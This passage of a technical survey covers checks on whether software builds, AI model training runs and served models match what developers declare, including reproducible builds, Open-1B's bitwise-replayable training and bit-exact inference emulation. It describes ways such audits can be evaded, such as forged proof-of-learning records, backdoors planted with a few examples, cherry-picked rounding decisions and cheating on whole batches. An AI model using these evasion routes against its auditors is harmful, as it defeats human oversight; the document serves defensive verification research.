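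Dietrich and White traced most of the variation to files that describe the package, such as one that names the version of the build tool. A change in any of these files also changes the file that lists the hashes of everything in the package. They wrote a program that ignores differences that fixed rules can explain. Among rebuilds that started from matching source, 60.2% of macaron's packages and 78.9% of oss-rebuild's were equivalent to the published ones under these rules. This is a useful compromise, but the auditor has to trust the rules about which differences are harmless, which an exact match would not require.

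Oss-rebuild could not rebuild LiteLLM 1.83.13, published after the March attack, because it did not support the project's build tool. Macaron could not rebuild a test release of LiteLLM 1.84.0 because a build tool was missing. These failures suggest that users could not have relied on automatic rebuilds to expose the two attacks on LiteLLM.

### Same compiler, same hidden code

A matching rebuild is evidence that the supplier's build server did nothing that the rebuilder's machine didn't also do, but it is not evidence about anything the two machines share, including the compiler. Lamb and Zacchiroli's definition requires every rebuilder to use the same toolchain, and Debian's .buildinfo files specify the exact version of GCC. If that copy of GCC contained a backdoor like Thompson's, every rebuilder would install it, produce the same backdoored program and publish the same hash.

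Diverse double-compiling would help detect a compromised compiler because it brings in an unrelated one, whereas adding more rebuilders that use the same compiler would not. It needs a compiler build that others can repeat, so an auditor who suspects both the supplier's build server and its compiler needs reproducible builds and a second compiler. Two projects have partly combined the two methods.

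The first is Go, a programming language developed at Google. Its compiler is written in Go, so building it requires an earlier Go compiler. Since version 1.21, released in August 2023, the resulting toolchain has depended only on its source and the system it is meant for, not on the builder's operating system or the version of Go used to start the build. Russ Cox, who led the Go project at the time, described the method on its blog. The project publishes a program that rebuilds each release and compares it with the official download, and posts the results of nightly runs. The comparison leaves out the signatures on Mac programs because nobody else has the key to make them.

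The supplier does these nightly runs itself, but outsiders can do the same, and the programmer Andrew Ayer runs an independent service that does. The starting compiler should not affect the result, so a verifier can also use a different one, which makes the check similar to diverse double-compiling. Two recent versions of Go would not be very diverse, because the older one was used in building the newer. But Go's compiler was written in C until 2015, so a verifier can start with a C compiler of her choice, build the last version of Go written in C, and then build the later versions in sequence.

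The second project, GNU Guix, tries to avoid starting from a ready-made compiler. Its developers once started from about 250 megabytes of existing executables. Since 2023 they have been able to start from the 357-byte program mentioned earlier, which turns hexadecimal digits typed as text into the corresponding bytes and is small enough to check by hand. They use it to build a slightly more capable tool, then a simple assembler and a very basic C compiler. From those they build GNU Mes, then Tiny C, an old version of GCC and finally a modern one. More than 22,000 packages depend on this chain.

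Besides the 357 bytes, the build needs a prebuilt Scheme interpreter of about 25 megabytes, which directs the early steps, and an existing Linux kernel to run on. The chain also moves much of the trust into source code. A verifier no longer needs to trust an old GCC executable, but someone must have read the source of every stage.

| Method | What the verifier no longer has to trust | What she still has to trust |
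|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding with the recorded toolchain, as for Debian | The supplier's build server and download site | The source and the shared compiler |
| Rebuilding Go from an unrelated compiler | The build server and the supplied Go compiler | The source, and that the starting compilers do not share a backdoor |
| Building everything from source, as in Guix | Ready-made compilers and basic tools | The source of every stage, the 357-byte program, the Scheme interpreter and the kernel |

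In all three cases she also has to trust her hardware.

### What an independent AI toolchain would cost

Cesarano and Monperrus measured 48 open-source projects, and their figures give some idea of how much software an auditor would have to deal with. The projects list only 4,664 of their 11,508 packages directly, and the rest are included because those packages need them. Of the roughly 392 million lines of code, 82.6 million belong to the projects themselves, and nearly four times as many come from dependencies.

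This is one plausible collection, not a survey of what AI developers run. Cesarano and Monperrus used a language model to suggest projects for each function, and kept those with documented use in production. A company might need fewer projects, but the count leaves out GPU drivers and the indirect dependencies of C and C++ programs, where a subverted compiler would matter most.

An auditor using an independent toolchain would need to rebuild the packages with tools from another source and investigate the mismatches, but would not need to rewrite all this code. The amount of work depends heavily on how many untampered packages fail to match. If the 11,508 packages failed at the same rate as those in Debian 12, there would be about 360 mismatches. At the rate for PyPI, there would be about 10,300. At fifteen minutes each, investigating them would take about 90 hours in the first case and nearly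 2,600 in the second, which is more than a year's work for one person. These figures are not forecasts, because the packages come from six different collections and some failures would take days to explain.

The auditor could avoid most of this work if others had already done it. Debian's rebuilders publish their results. But AI developers often install software from PyPI or start from NVIDIA's ready-made container images, and a rebuild of Debian's package provides no evidence about copies from those sources.

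She would also need a second compiler for each language the projects use, including Python, C, C++, Go, Java, Scala and Rust. C and C++ have several independent compilers, but Rust and Scala have few that could build a large modern program. Covering the whole collection seems infeasible for a single audit, but she might be able to cover just the evaluation harness and the packages it loads.

### PyTorch, CUDA and serving engines

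None of the studies described here gives a reproducibility rate for PyTorch, NVIDIA's CUDA libraries, or serving engines such as vLLM, which run finished models for users. Dietrich and White excluded packages with compiled parts, such as PyTorch and vLLM, because neither of their tools can build them. The PyPI rate therefore doesn't apply to PyTorch, which might well be harder to reproduce because its build also involves GPU compilers.

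Outsiders can't currently measure whether the CUDA libraries whose source NVIDIA keeps private build reproducibly. Debian's newer service covers the distribution's main section and its firmware, but not the CUDA toolkit, which is in a separate section for non-free software.

In *free software activities in september 2025*, Lamb (2025) mentions submitting a patch for a reproducibility problem in llama.cpp, a smaller but popular engine for running language models on ordinary computers. So at least one build of it had a problem, but this single report isn't enough to estimate how often such problems occur.

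People who run AI models with llama.cpp usually download a quantised copy, in which someone has rounded the weights to fewer digits. Quantising is closer to compiling software than training is, because the same program on the same machine produces the same file every time. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of these files on Hugging Face to see whether an outsider could recreate them from the information supplied.

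None of the 198 recorded the build environment of the quantising program, such as its compiler and settings, and the file format has no place for this. Only 19 named the version of llama.cpp. None therefore met Liu and Tsai's strict standard, which requires a complete record. However, the original weights and any calibration data appeared to be public for 148 of the 198.

They then tried to recreate eight files from four collections that were better documented than most. With only the published information, one file matched. After they supplied two missing settings, seven matched on an Intel-type processor. The first setting specified how finely to round each part of the model, and they could read it from the finished file. The second was a compiler option that lets some processors multiply and add in a single step. This rounds once instead of twice, and the difference can change the stored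 weights. Turning the option off made the results agree across processors in most cases, with no measurable loss of quality in the model they tested.

This is encouraging because a publisher could record both settings in a few lines. An exact match is worth the effort because when honestly made copies differ, a verifier has to decide how much difference to tolerate. In Liu and Tsai's tests, someone could have altered up to about 0.2% of the weights, spread evenly, without exceeding the normal variation. A small change aimed at one part of the model also escaped their statistical test.

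The calibration measurements were harder to reproduce. Publishers often run the model on sample text and save a file of measurements to decide which weights need the most precision. Liu and Tsai repeated this for one model with the same text and the same version of llama.cpp. None of the 186 sets of measurements matched the published ones exactly, although the typical difference was only about 0.005%. When they used their own measurements to quantise the model, 141 of its 335 blocks of weights changed. An auditor would have to use the publisher's measurement file to recreate the published model.

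## Experiments in rerunning AI training to check it

An auditor who doubts a developer's account of how it trained a model could repeat the training and compare the weights, much as Debian's rebuilders repeat a build and compare the packages. For most models this comparison fails, because repeating the training gives different weights even when the account is true. Researchers have tried tolerating the differences, recording where they arise and removing them. The most complete attempt to remove them is *OPEN-1B* (September 2026), in which Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at Gensyn, a machine-learning company, present a small language model whose training others can in principle replay bit for bit.

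### Why a rerun gives different weights

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the rounded result. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits might have to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Addition in floating point, the usual computer format for fractions, is therefore not associative, which means that (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c).

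These errors start small but can grow suddenly. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, give the example of adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding them in that order gives about 23.382814, while swapping the last two gives 23.3828125, which is about two millionths less. But AI models often store numbers in 16 bits, and the nearest 16-bit values are 23.375 and 23.390625. The smaller sum lies exactly halfway between them and rounds down, while the larger one rounds up, making the gap about 8,000 times as wide.

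A software build contains little arithmetic of this kind, so sorting a file list or fixing a date is often enough to make it reproducible. Training consists almost entirely of such arithmetic, and any difference in a result carries over into every later step. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software and random seed, and got different weights on each type. Such models can have similar overall accuracy but give different outputs for individual inputs.

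Much of the trouble comes from the way each type of GPU divides a long sum among its parallel threads. Chips also differ in smaller ways, which Donaghy and colleagues had to find one by one:

- Compilers use fused operations, the single-step multiply-and-add that altered some of Liu and Tsai's quantised weights, on some chips but not on others.
- Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, while NVIDIA's normally keep them.
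- To divide by a whole number, an ordinary processor divides, but NVIDIA's software multiplies by the reciprocal. The results can differ in the last digit.
- The same random seed gives three different sequences on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU.

Large training runs are harder to reproduce exactly. Data-loading software usually divides examples according to the number of GPUs, so a run on 40 GPUs processes different batches from a run on 48. After each batch, the machines also add up their gradients, the adjustments that each has calculated for the weights. The standard communication library sets the order of addition based on the layout of the cluster.

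### Deterministic and bitwise reproducible

A deterministic computation gives the same result every time on one machine. A bitwise reproducible computation also gives that result, to the last bit, on different hardware. PyTorch has a deterministic mode, but according to Gensyn's documentation, NVIDIA's A100 and H100 chips still give different results from each other in this mode.

If a training run is only deterministic, an auditor needs the same kind of hardware as the developer to repeat it. For a large model, she would probably have to use the developer's own cluster and trust the developer's drivers and system software. Bitwise reproducibility would let her use a machine that the developer has never touched.

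### Accepting an approximate match

The earliest schemes allowed for slight differences between a rerun and the original training. In proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the developer saves checkpoints during training and records which data it used between them. A verifier reruns some of the stretches between checkpoints, usually those in which the weights changed most, and accepts them if the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones. This tolerance also made cheating possible. Several groups showed that they could forge such a record, one of them in the 2023 paper *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*.

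In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed using the idea to enforce rules on large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, developers would keep enough records to show how each snapshot arose, and governments would track who owned the chips. The plan depended on a reliable way to check those records. Later that year, Shavit, Dami Choi and David Duvenaud suggested one, called proof-of-training-data. Models tend to do unusually well on examples they have just seen, so a verifier can test whether each snapshot does unusually well on the data that the developer says came just before it. Srivastava and colleagues accept that this method resists several known attacks on proof-of-learning, but object that the tendency may not always hold and that the method covers only supervised learning, in which the training data include the right answers.

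*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a newer scheme, makes a better case for approximate matching. It compares gradients instead of weights, and looks at the whole spread of differences because a single total can hide a large change to a few weights. The researchers set a boundary based on how much honest reruns differed between GPUs. With fixed settings, honest stretches of training crossed the boundary less than 0.5% of the time. The scheme caught every case they tried of skipped data, outdated gradients, altered data and reduced precision. They also tried an attack designed to stay inside the boundary, and it never changed the model as intended. The same attack defeated proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data in at least one setting each. Checking added only 14.3% to the computation.

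These are good results, but Su and colleagues tested only the attacks they had thought of, on fine-tuning that a customer hands to another company. They don't claim to detect changes that leave no trace in the gradients, and they exclude attacks on the optimizer's state, the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight. The scheme also needs someone honest to measure the normal variation, because a developer measuring it for its own audit could set the boundary too wide.

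### Recording the rounding decisions

To get an exact match, Srivastava and colleagues have the trainer calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer of the model. Results from two types of GPU usually differ only in the last few of the extra digits, so both round to the same 32-bit number. Occasionally the results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, as in the example with 23.3828125. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded whenever a result is close enough to a boundary that another GPU might round it differently, and the auditor rounds the same way.

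If the training was honest, the auditor's checkpoints should have the same hashes as the trainer's. If they don't, the two sides compare hashes halfway through the run, then halfway through whichever part contains the first disagreement, and so on until they find the stretch in which they diverged. A judge can then settle the dispute by rerunning only that stretch.

The experiments used two small models. ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, was trained from scratch on 50,000 images, and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, was fine-tuned on text by Shakespeare. The final weights were identical for every pairing of the three GPU types. With rounding but without the recorded decisions, the models still diverged.

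In a typical step, the auditor needed the trainer's decision only 20 to 25 times, or for a few in every hundred million decisions recorded. The compressed records for GPT-2 took up about 20 megabytes per step. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The code is public, so an auditor could inspect and modify it. The scheme does not yet cover training spread over several machines.

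The auditor depends on the trainer for the rounding record. A dishonest trainer could choose the direction of the few roundings in that record, compare the resulting models and keep the one it liked best. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer could not plant a backdoor of its choice this way, because every candidate would still come from the agreed data and settings. Their argument seems right, although they leave a full analysis to future work.

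### Two trainers and a referee

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), from Gensyn and New York University, does away with the rounding record. Arun and colleagues object that the earlier scheme works only if the errors stay within the extra digits, which nobody can guarantee. The earlier scheme also requires higher precision than the final model uses, while developers increasingly train at low precision to save money. Their library, RepOps, instead makes every chip add numbers in the same order. For matrix multiplication, the main operation in a neural network, the chip can calculate the entries of the result in parallel but must add the terms within each entry one after another.

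In Verde, a client gives the same training job to two or more companies and accepts the result if the companies' hashes agree. If they disagree, a referee finds the first training step where they diverged, then the first operation within that step that differs, such as a single matrix multiplication. The referee redoes that operation and rejects whichever company got it wrong. This takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model, so the client can act as the referee.

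One honest company is enough to guarantee the right result, however many dishonest ones there are. If all are dishonest, the referee still accepts one of their answers, and if they agree on a false answer, there is no dispute to settle. To use this method in an audit, someone would have to give a second company the developer's data and code and pay it to repeat the whole run.

A developer could instead supply a short cryptographic proof that it had run the training program correctly, without needing a second trainer. But Arun and colleagues estimate that making such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. With RepOps, by comparison, a Llama model with about a billion parameters took 67% longer to train on an A100 and nearly five times as long on an older chip with less memory. At the time, the library supported only 32-bit arithmetic and one GPU at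 a time.

### Open-1B

Donaghy and colleagues extended RepOps to a cluster with Open-1B, a model with 1.61 billion parameters. They trained it on 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words) using 48 H100 GPUs in six rented machines. The run took 80,957 steps and lasted 29.5 days, including stoppages.

To make the arithmetic reproducible, the library holds all hardware to the limits of the least capable. Apple's GPUs turn the smallest numbers into zero, for example, so every other chip must do the same. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence. The order of the training data is fixed before the software divides the data among GPUs, so a single machine can reconstruct exactly what the cluster read. The machines also combine their gradients in a fixed order.

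The software computed a hash at every step, covering the data, weights, gradients and optimizer state, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. To replay a typical step from a checkpoint, an auditor's computer does the work of each of the 48 GPUs in turn, processing that GPU's share of the 1,152 text sequences. It adds the gradients in the same order as the cluster did, updates the weights and compares the resulting hash with the published one. The audit software is meant to run on consumer NVIDIA GPUs, ordinary processors and Apple computers.

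Replaying training on "ordinary hardware" would be slow. Eight H100s processed about 42,100 tokens per second without hashing, which suggests that one H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step of 4.7 million tokens. Most home computers would be much slower. Because there is a checkpoint only every 100 steps, an auditor checking step 150 would apparently have to replay from step 100. One H100 would need about a day for each stretch of 100 steps and nearly two and a half years for the whole run.

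Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many people to share the audit, each certifying some of the steps. This would work well against a developer that cheated throughout training, but less well against one that cheated rarely. If 1% of the steps were false, auditors who checked 1,000 steps at random would almost certainly find one. If only one step were false, their chance of finding it would be about 1.2%. Rare cheating matters because, as the paper points out, a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor. Anyone who relied on the shared result would also have to trust that the other auditors had actually checked the steps they certified.

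The paper reports only the team's own checks. Engineering problems interrupted training, so the team completed it in seven segments, each starting from an earlier checkpoint. Some steps therefore ran twice, and the team compared their hashes to validate the restarts. This is useful evidence that the run was deterministic on the cluster, but much weaker evidence that an outsider with a different computer would get the same hashes.

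### The cost in speed and quality

For comparison, the team trained the same model on the same data with ordinary PyTorch, using 16-bit numbers. Open-1B used 8-bit numbers for much of its arithmetic. The table gives training speeds in tokens per second.

| Setup | 8 GPUs | 48 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| Open-1B's software, without hashing | 42,100 | 217,500 |
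| PyTorch's advantage | 6.8 times | 5.2 times |
| Open-1B's software, hashing every step | 40,000 | 169,400 |
| PyTorch's advantage | 7.2 times | 6.7 times |

Donaghy and colleagues summarise the running time as about five times that of optimised PyTorch. That figure is fair for the reproducible arithmetic on six machines, but the real run also hashed every step. With hashing, which took about six seconds per step, the run was nearly seven times slower than PyTorch. Without hashing, the gap is narrower on six machines than on one, mainly because the slow network between machines slowed PyTorch more.

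The 8-bit arithmetic also makes the speed comparison look better than it would at equal precision. With 16-bit numbers, the reproducible software was 12.2 times slower than PyTorch on one machine. The team used 8-bit numbers to recover some of that speed, but this made the model worse. By the end of training, Open-1B's loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, was about 0.2 higher than the PyTorch version's, so the PyTorch version typically gave the correct token about 22% more probability.

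Open-1B also averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, against 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). OLMo 2 1B had trained on ten times as much text, so this gap is weak evidence of how much reproducibility reduces quality. The comparison with PyTorch is better evidence because both models used the same data. Reproducible arithmetic at higher precision might have avoided most of the loss in quality, but it would have made the run even slower.

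### Whose tools the audit uses

An auditor of Open-1B uses tools from Gensyn, which trained the model, wrote the RepOps library and supplies the audit software. The paper lists RepOps among the things provided to the public, but its conclusion calls the library "proprietary".

This is the same problem as with Thompson's compiler. If RepOps contained hidden code that altered the gradients, the cluster and the auditor's computer would both run it, and their hashes would match. Using a different kind of computer would not necessarily help, because the library is designed to give the same result on every kind. There is no sign of such code in RepOps, and Gensyn has no obvious reason to include it. But an auditor who can't read or replace the library has to trust that the code isn't there, and Open-1B is supposed to make that kind of trust unnecessary.

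A replay would also fail to detect an honest mistake in the library. During an earlier run, Donaghy and colleagues found that their 8-bit attention routine was producing gradients of zero for one part of the model, which slowly destabilised training. They noticed because the size of the gradients gradually increased. An auditor who had replayed those steps with the same routine would have got the same faulty gradients, so the replay would have matched the original run perfectly.

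The paper links to its training code, data, checkpoints and audit software, which it says are public. Less of RepOps itself seems to be open. Arun and colleagues published a demonstration for some Llama models in 2025. Gensyn also uses RepOps in REE, a product for running finished models reproducibly. According to Gensyn's documentation, the scripts around REE are open source, but REE downloads proprietary components from the company's servers.

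According to the same documentation, version 0.6.0 of REE changed the exact output of one operation, so some records made with version 0.5.0 no longer verify with the current release. If the same happened to the audit software for Open-1B, an honest checkpoint could fail. The auditor would need the old library to find out why, so she would want to keep her own copy.

Nobody appears to have published a replacement for RepOps, though someone could in principle write one. The paper describes many of RepOps's conventions, and a second library that followed all of them should produce the same bits. Matching results would be strong evidence that neither library contained hidden code. Microsoft's RepDL, an open-source library from 2023, fixes the order of operations, but it would match RepOps only if it also handled fused operations, tiny numbers and many other details the same way.

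No outside group seems to have published an audit of Open-1B either. In mid-November 2026, Gensyn's home page listed none among its recent news and research. A few people may have checked some steps without announcing it, and two or three months is not long. Short of an audit, the approach has had some recognition from specialists. *Verification of Machine Learning Programs via Bitwise-Reproducible Operators* (Arun, St Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) won the best poster award at a leading security conference in May.

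### Repeating a run with different tools

Another experiment changed almost the whole toolchain and did not try to match the original exactly. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) retrained a 7-billion-parameter model that Ai2 had trained with PyTorch on GPUs. They used MaxText, Google's training software, on Google's TPU chips. Ai2 had published its data, code, settings and logs. The Google team started from Ai2's initial weights and trained on about 5.93 trillion tokens, nearly 15 times as many as were used for Open-1B.

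The new run followed Ai2's published loss curve and ended at the same loss. The team also compared the models on text that neither had trained on. At one point the training loss made the MaxText model look better than the original, but the tests on new text showed that a fault in the data-loading software had let it memorise some of its training examples.

A replay of Open-1B would not have found that kind of fault if the trainer and the auditor had used the same faulty software. But matching loss curves can't rule out a backdoor planted with a few examples, because those examples would hardly affect the average loss. Exact replay is better at detecting secret changes to a run, and an independent rerun is better at detecting mistakes in the tools. In this case Ai2 also helped write up the results, so the check was not fully independent of the original developer.

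Such a rerun takes about as much computation as the original training, which limits its use in audits. But it needs no special arithmetic and didn't slow the chips down. The Google run reached 44.5% of its chips' theoretical speed, compared with about 5% for Open-1B. The run was also nearly deterministic on its own hardware. After a machine failed during a later stage of training, the team repeated 127 steps and logged the same losses to three decimal places.

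### What a matching replay leaves open

If RepOps works as the paper describes, a matching step shows that the declared data and recipe turned one set of weights into the next, and a match at every step shows that they turned the random starting weights into the finished model. An auditor can learn much less from a checkpoint's hash or the developer's records. Open-1B suggests that the usual tools, rather than training itself, prevent trained weights from being reproduced bit for bit, which Cesarano and Monperrus described as impossible in April 2026.

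A full replay would do much to settle the imaginary developer's claim that it had filtered private medical records out of its training data. The auditor could search the declared data for such records. If there were none and every step of the replay matched the original run, the model could not have learned them from undeclared data during that run.

An auditor who reruns the training would still have to judge the declared data. Open-1B's dataset contains 332 million documents, mostly web pages, which the team took from public collections and filtered by simple rules. Nobody has read them all. Someone could have planted harmful examples on the web before the original collectors gathered the pages, and a perfect replay would include those examples. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit does not remove biases from a model, but they think it makes an auditor "absolutely certain which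 biases may be present". This seems too strong, because an auditor can know every document in the dataset without knowing what the model learned from them.

A company that keeps its data secret would also have to show them to the auditor. Srivastava and colleagues point out that a company that fine-tunes its own closed models can use their scheme only if it is willing to show the auditor the weights. An audit shared among strangers is therefore realistic for open models, but probably not for the models that most concern regulators.

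Open-1B also stops after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Commercial developers then train their models further, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. An audit of pretraining alone would not detect a backdoor added during this later training. Replaying reinforcement learning would be harder, because the model generates much of its own training data as it trains. If the model uses outside tools, such as a search engine, the auditor also needs a record of what they returned, which the developer would normally supply.

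Developers have their own reasons to want exact arithmetic in reinforcement learning. They often use one program to generate the model's attempts and another to update its weights. *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reports that tiny differences between the two programs' calculations can make training unstable. The team, at Google, made the calculations agree exactly on TPUs. This work might help auditors, but agreement between two programs on one company's chips is much weaker than reproducibility on anyone's hardware.

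A developer could pass an audit of one run while keeping another secret. To find the secret run, a verifier has to monitor the chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, a paper from November 2026, explores whether measuring the electric current a GPU draws can reveal work its operator did not declare. The method compares the measurements with a reference recording, and it can fail without warning if the operator has corrupted that recording.

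### Scale

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the details of their largest training runs, but an open project gives some idea of how large such runs can be. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of which are active for any one token, and a training set of 18 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb estimates computation by multiplying active parameters by tokens, and by that measure this run takes more than 600 times as much computation as training Open-1B. The leading companies' runs are presumably larger.

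An ordinary computer could not replay even one step of the Marin model's training run in the same way. At Open-1B's precision, the weights and optimizer state take 10 bytes per parameter, or about 16 gigabytes for Open-1B, which fits on a good consumer GPU. The Marin model would need more than 5 terabytes at the same precision, so an auditor would need her own cluster or access to the developer's.

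A developer would also be reluctant to run its largest training job five to seven times slower for an audit. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of the hashing time by moving that work onto the GPUs, and they see room to reduce the rest of the slowdown. Schemes that add less overhead have so far only worked on much smaller jobs, such as fine-tuning, and no frontier developer appears to have published a bitwise reproducible training run.

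## Experiments in checking which model or monitor ran

An auditor who has tested a checkpoint, or even replayed its training, doesn't know whether the company's product uses it. The company could answer users with a smaller model, round the weights more coarsely than it declared, or replace the monitor it described with a cheaper one. Running a trained model (inference) takes far less computation than training it, so exact checks are more practical for inference than for training. The auditor can recompute an output herself, rely on a signed record, or ask for a cryptographic proof or evidence from special hardware.

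### Recomputing an output

Auditors have usually settled for approximate matches between two runs of a model, because rounding depends on the order in which a GPU adds numbers. Cankaya (2026) found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that exact matches are often possible. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ran unmodified versions of two popular programs for serving models, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, on rented NVIDIA GPUs with no deterministic settings switched on. Repeated runs gave identical bits as long as they used the same type of GPU, software versions, number format, division of the model among GPUs, and batch size.

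Batch size, the number of requests a server processes together, changes from moment to moment with traffic and affects how the GPU divides long sums. The contents of the other requests in a batch never affected the result. The individual card didn't affect it either. A100s from two rental companies gave the same bits, and H100s matched H200s, which use the same arithmetic circuits.

The only truly random GPU routines were those in which parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya traced the randomness to certain routines for reading weights stored as rounded integers. Qwen3 8B, a small language model, gave results that varied between runs with one such routine and identical results with an alternative, so a developer can often avoid the randomness by changing a setting.

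### An emulator as an independent toolchain

An auditor who recomputes outputs on the same type of GPU relies on much of the same NVIDIA software as the developer. Cankaya therefore wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and predicts what a particular NVIDIA GPU will calculate. It reproduces the order in which the chip adds products, which digits the chip cuts off, and where the software rounds. NVIDIA's chips approximate some functions, such as exponentials, and the emulator looks up those results in data that Cankaya recorded from real GPUs. The data include a 4-gigabyte table that covers every possible 32-bit input to one function.

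Cankaya tested the emulator on Qwen3 4B. For the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each token separately, the emulator matched every number from A100, L40, L40S and H100 GPUs in the main tests. For the attention part, which relates tokens to one another, it matched all of the roughly 71 million numbers from an A100. It also matched a complete pass through the model's 36 layers. The known failure occurs on H100s with inputs shorter than about 250 tokens, where NVIDIA's library sometimes uses a proprietary routine that the emulator doesn't cover. With 100 tokens, 37.9% of the numbers in one step differed.

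The emulator is an example of an independent toolchain for AI. An auditor can run it without a GPU, an NVIDIA driver or an NVIDIA library. If hidden code in the developer's serving software altered a result, the emulator, which lacks that code, would produce different bits. Diverse double-compiling uses similar logic. An audit of Open-1B lacks this protection because the trainer and the auditor both use Gensyn's library.

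The emulator isn't wholly independent of NVIDIA. Cankaya filled its tables by testing NVIDIA's chips, and used NVIDIA's library to find out which routine the library picks for each size of matrix. If the chips made a systematic error, the emulator would probably copy it. This matters little to an auditor who only wants to know whether the declared model ran on the declared chips. A more serious limit is that the emulator handles only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Most leading models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of them. Cankaya inspected the code of one such model and found no arithmetic that the emulator lacks, but did not emulate the model.

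### What the developer still has to supply

To recompute an output, the auditor needs the input and the following details:

- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, in the number format used for deployment
- the way the developer divided the model among GPUs
- the software versions and any custom routines
- the batch size at each step.

She also needs the random seed and other sampling settings to reproduce the model's choice of words. If the server handles new prompts and unfinished replies together, she needs to know the lengths of both.

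The developer supplies most of these details, but the auditor doesn't have to trust them, because a false detail will usually produce different bits. However, batch sizes of four and five sometimes gave the same result, and batch size had no effect on the processing of prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. An exact match also doesn't show whether the GPU was an H100 or an H200.

The weights are harder to obtain because they are usually a company's most valuable secret. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recomputing outputs in facilities cut off from all networks, and this isolation might persuade a company to allow the recomputation.

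If the developer prepares the records after learning which ones the auditor will check, it can run the declared model then, even if it served users a different one earlier. The developer should therefore hand over hashes of the records as it serves users, and the auditor should later choose at random which records to check. Cankaya suggests hashing a set of internal numbers from near the end of the computation, since these depend on almost everything before them. The auditor should also compare some records with the replies users received.

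A verifier can check a random sample of the records instead of recomputing them all. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and she checks *k* of them, her chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give her a 96% chance. By Cankaya's estimates, emulating that many typical requests to a model with 100 billion active parameters would keep at least 30 server processors busy for a day. But these 3,200 requests come from only 50 batches of 64. If the developer cheated on whole batches at a time, she would in effect have made only 50 checks, and her chance would fall to about 5%.

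### Exact and approximate matches

Approximate checks need fewer details about the developer's setup. *TopLoc* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), an early scheme of this kind, takes short fingerprints of a model's internal numbers, designed to tolerate small differences. Such checks should detect a substituted model but may miss smaller changes, as Cankaya found by replaying A100 outputs on an H100 without the emulator. Changing the number format or the method of calculating attention produced differences 5 to 27 times larger than those between the two chips, but the effects of changing the batch size or the division of the model among GPUs were indistinguishable from ordinary variation. Cankaya worries that a developer could hide extra work or secret messages within that variation.

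In *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, Chen (2026) planted five kinds of rounding and scaling fault in a model that uses 8-bit integers, then ran seven checks designed to compare GPU routines. Four of the five faults passed every check. These four moved a result by at most one step between neighbouring numbers in the output format, which the checks had to allow because correct routines can differ by that much.

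Chen also found a way to make two correct routines agree exactly. Models of this kind add up integers, which needs no rounding, and then multiply the total by scale factors, which normally requires rounding. If every scale factor is a power of two, the multiplication changes only the number's exponent, so the order of the multiplications no longer matters. Of the 196 layers tested in one model, the two routines agreed in 8 with ordinary scale factors and in all 196 with powers of two. At three model sizes up to 14 billion parameters, the change also made both routines produce identical text for all eight test prompts, up from none. It raised or lowered the models' perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by less than half a percent. Chen used only one type of GPU, but the result suggests that an auditor could check one GPU routine against another without a tolerance.

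Karim (2026), in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, goes further by using integers for the whole calculation. A small language model gave the same hash on an Apple processor and an AMD one. GLM-4.5-Air, with 107 billion parameters, gave the same hash on one machine as when split across three. A developer would have to serve this integer version to its users, and Karim doesn't claim that it's faster than ordinary inference. Karim also leaves protection against a dishonest server to future work.

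### What deterministic inference costs

Cankaya's approach barely slows the server, which keeps its normal routines and records one extra number per step. A developer can instead use batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Published estimates of how much these routines slow the server vary widely. Cankaya cites a loss of about 20% of throughput (the number of tokens a server handles per second) for routines from the company Thinking Machines. He also cites DeepSeek's claim of minimal overhead for its V4 model. In *CoRun* (2026), Zhao, Yang and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% with vLLM's batch-invariant mode. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a 56% drop in throughput when a single request in a batch needed a deterministic answer.

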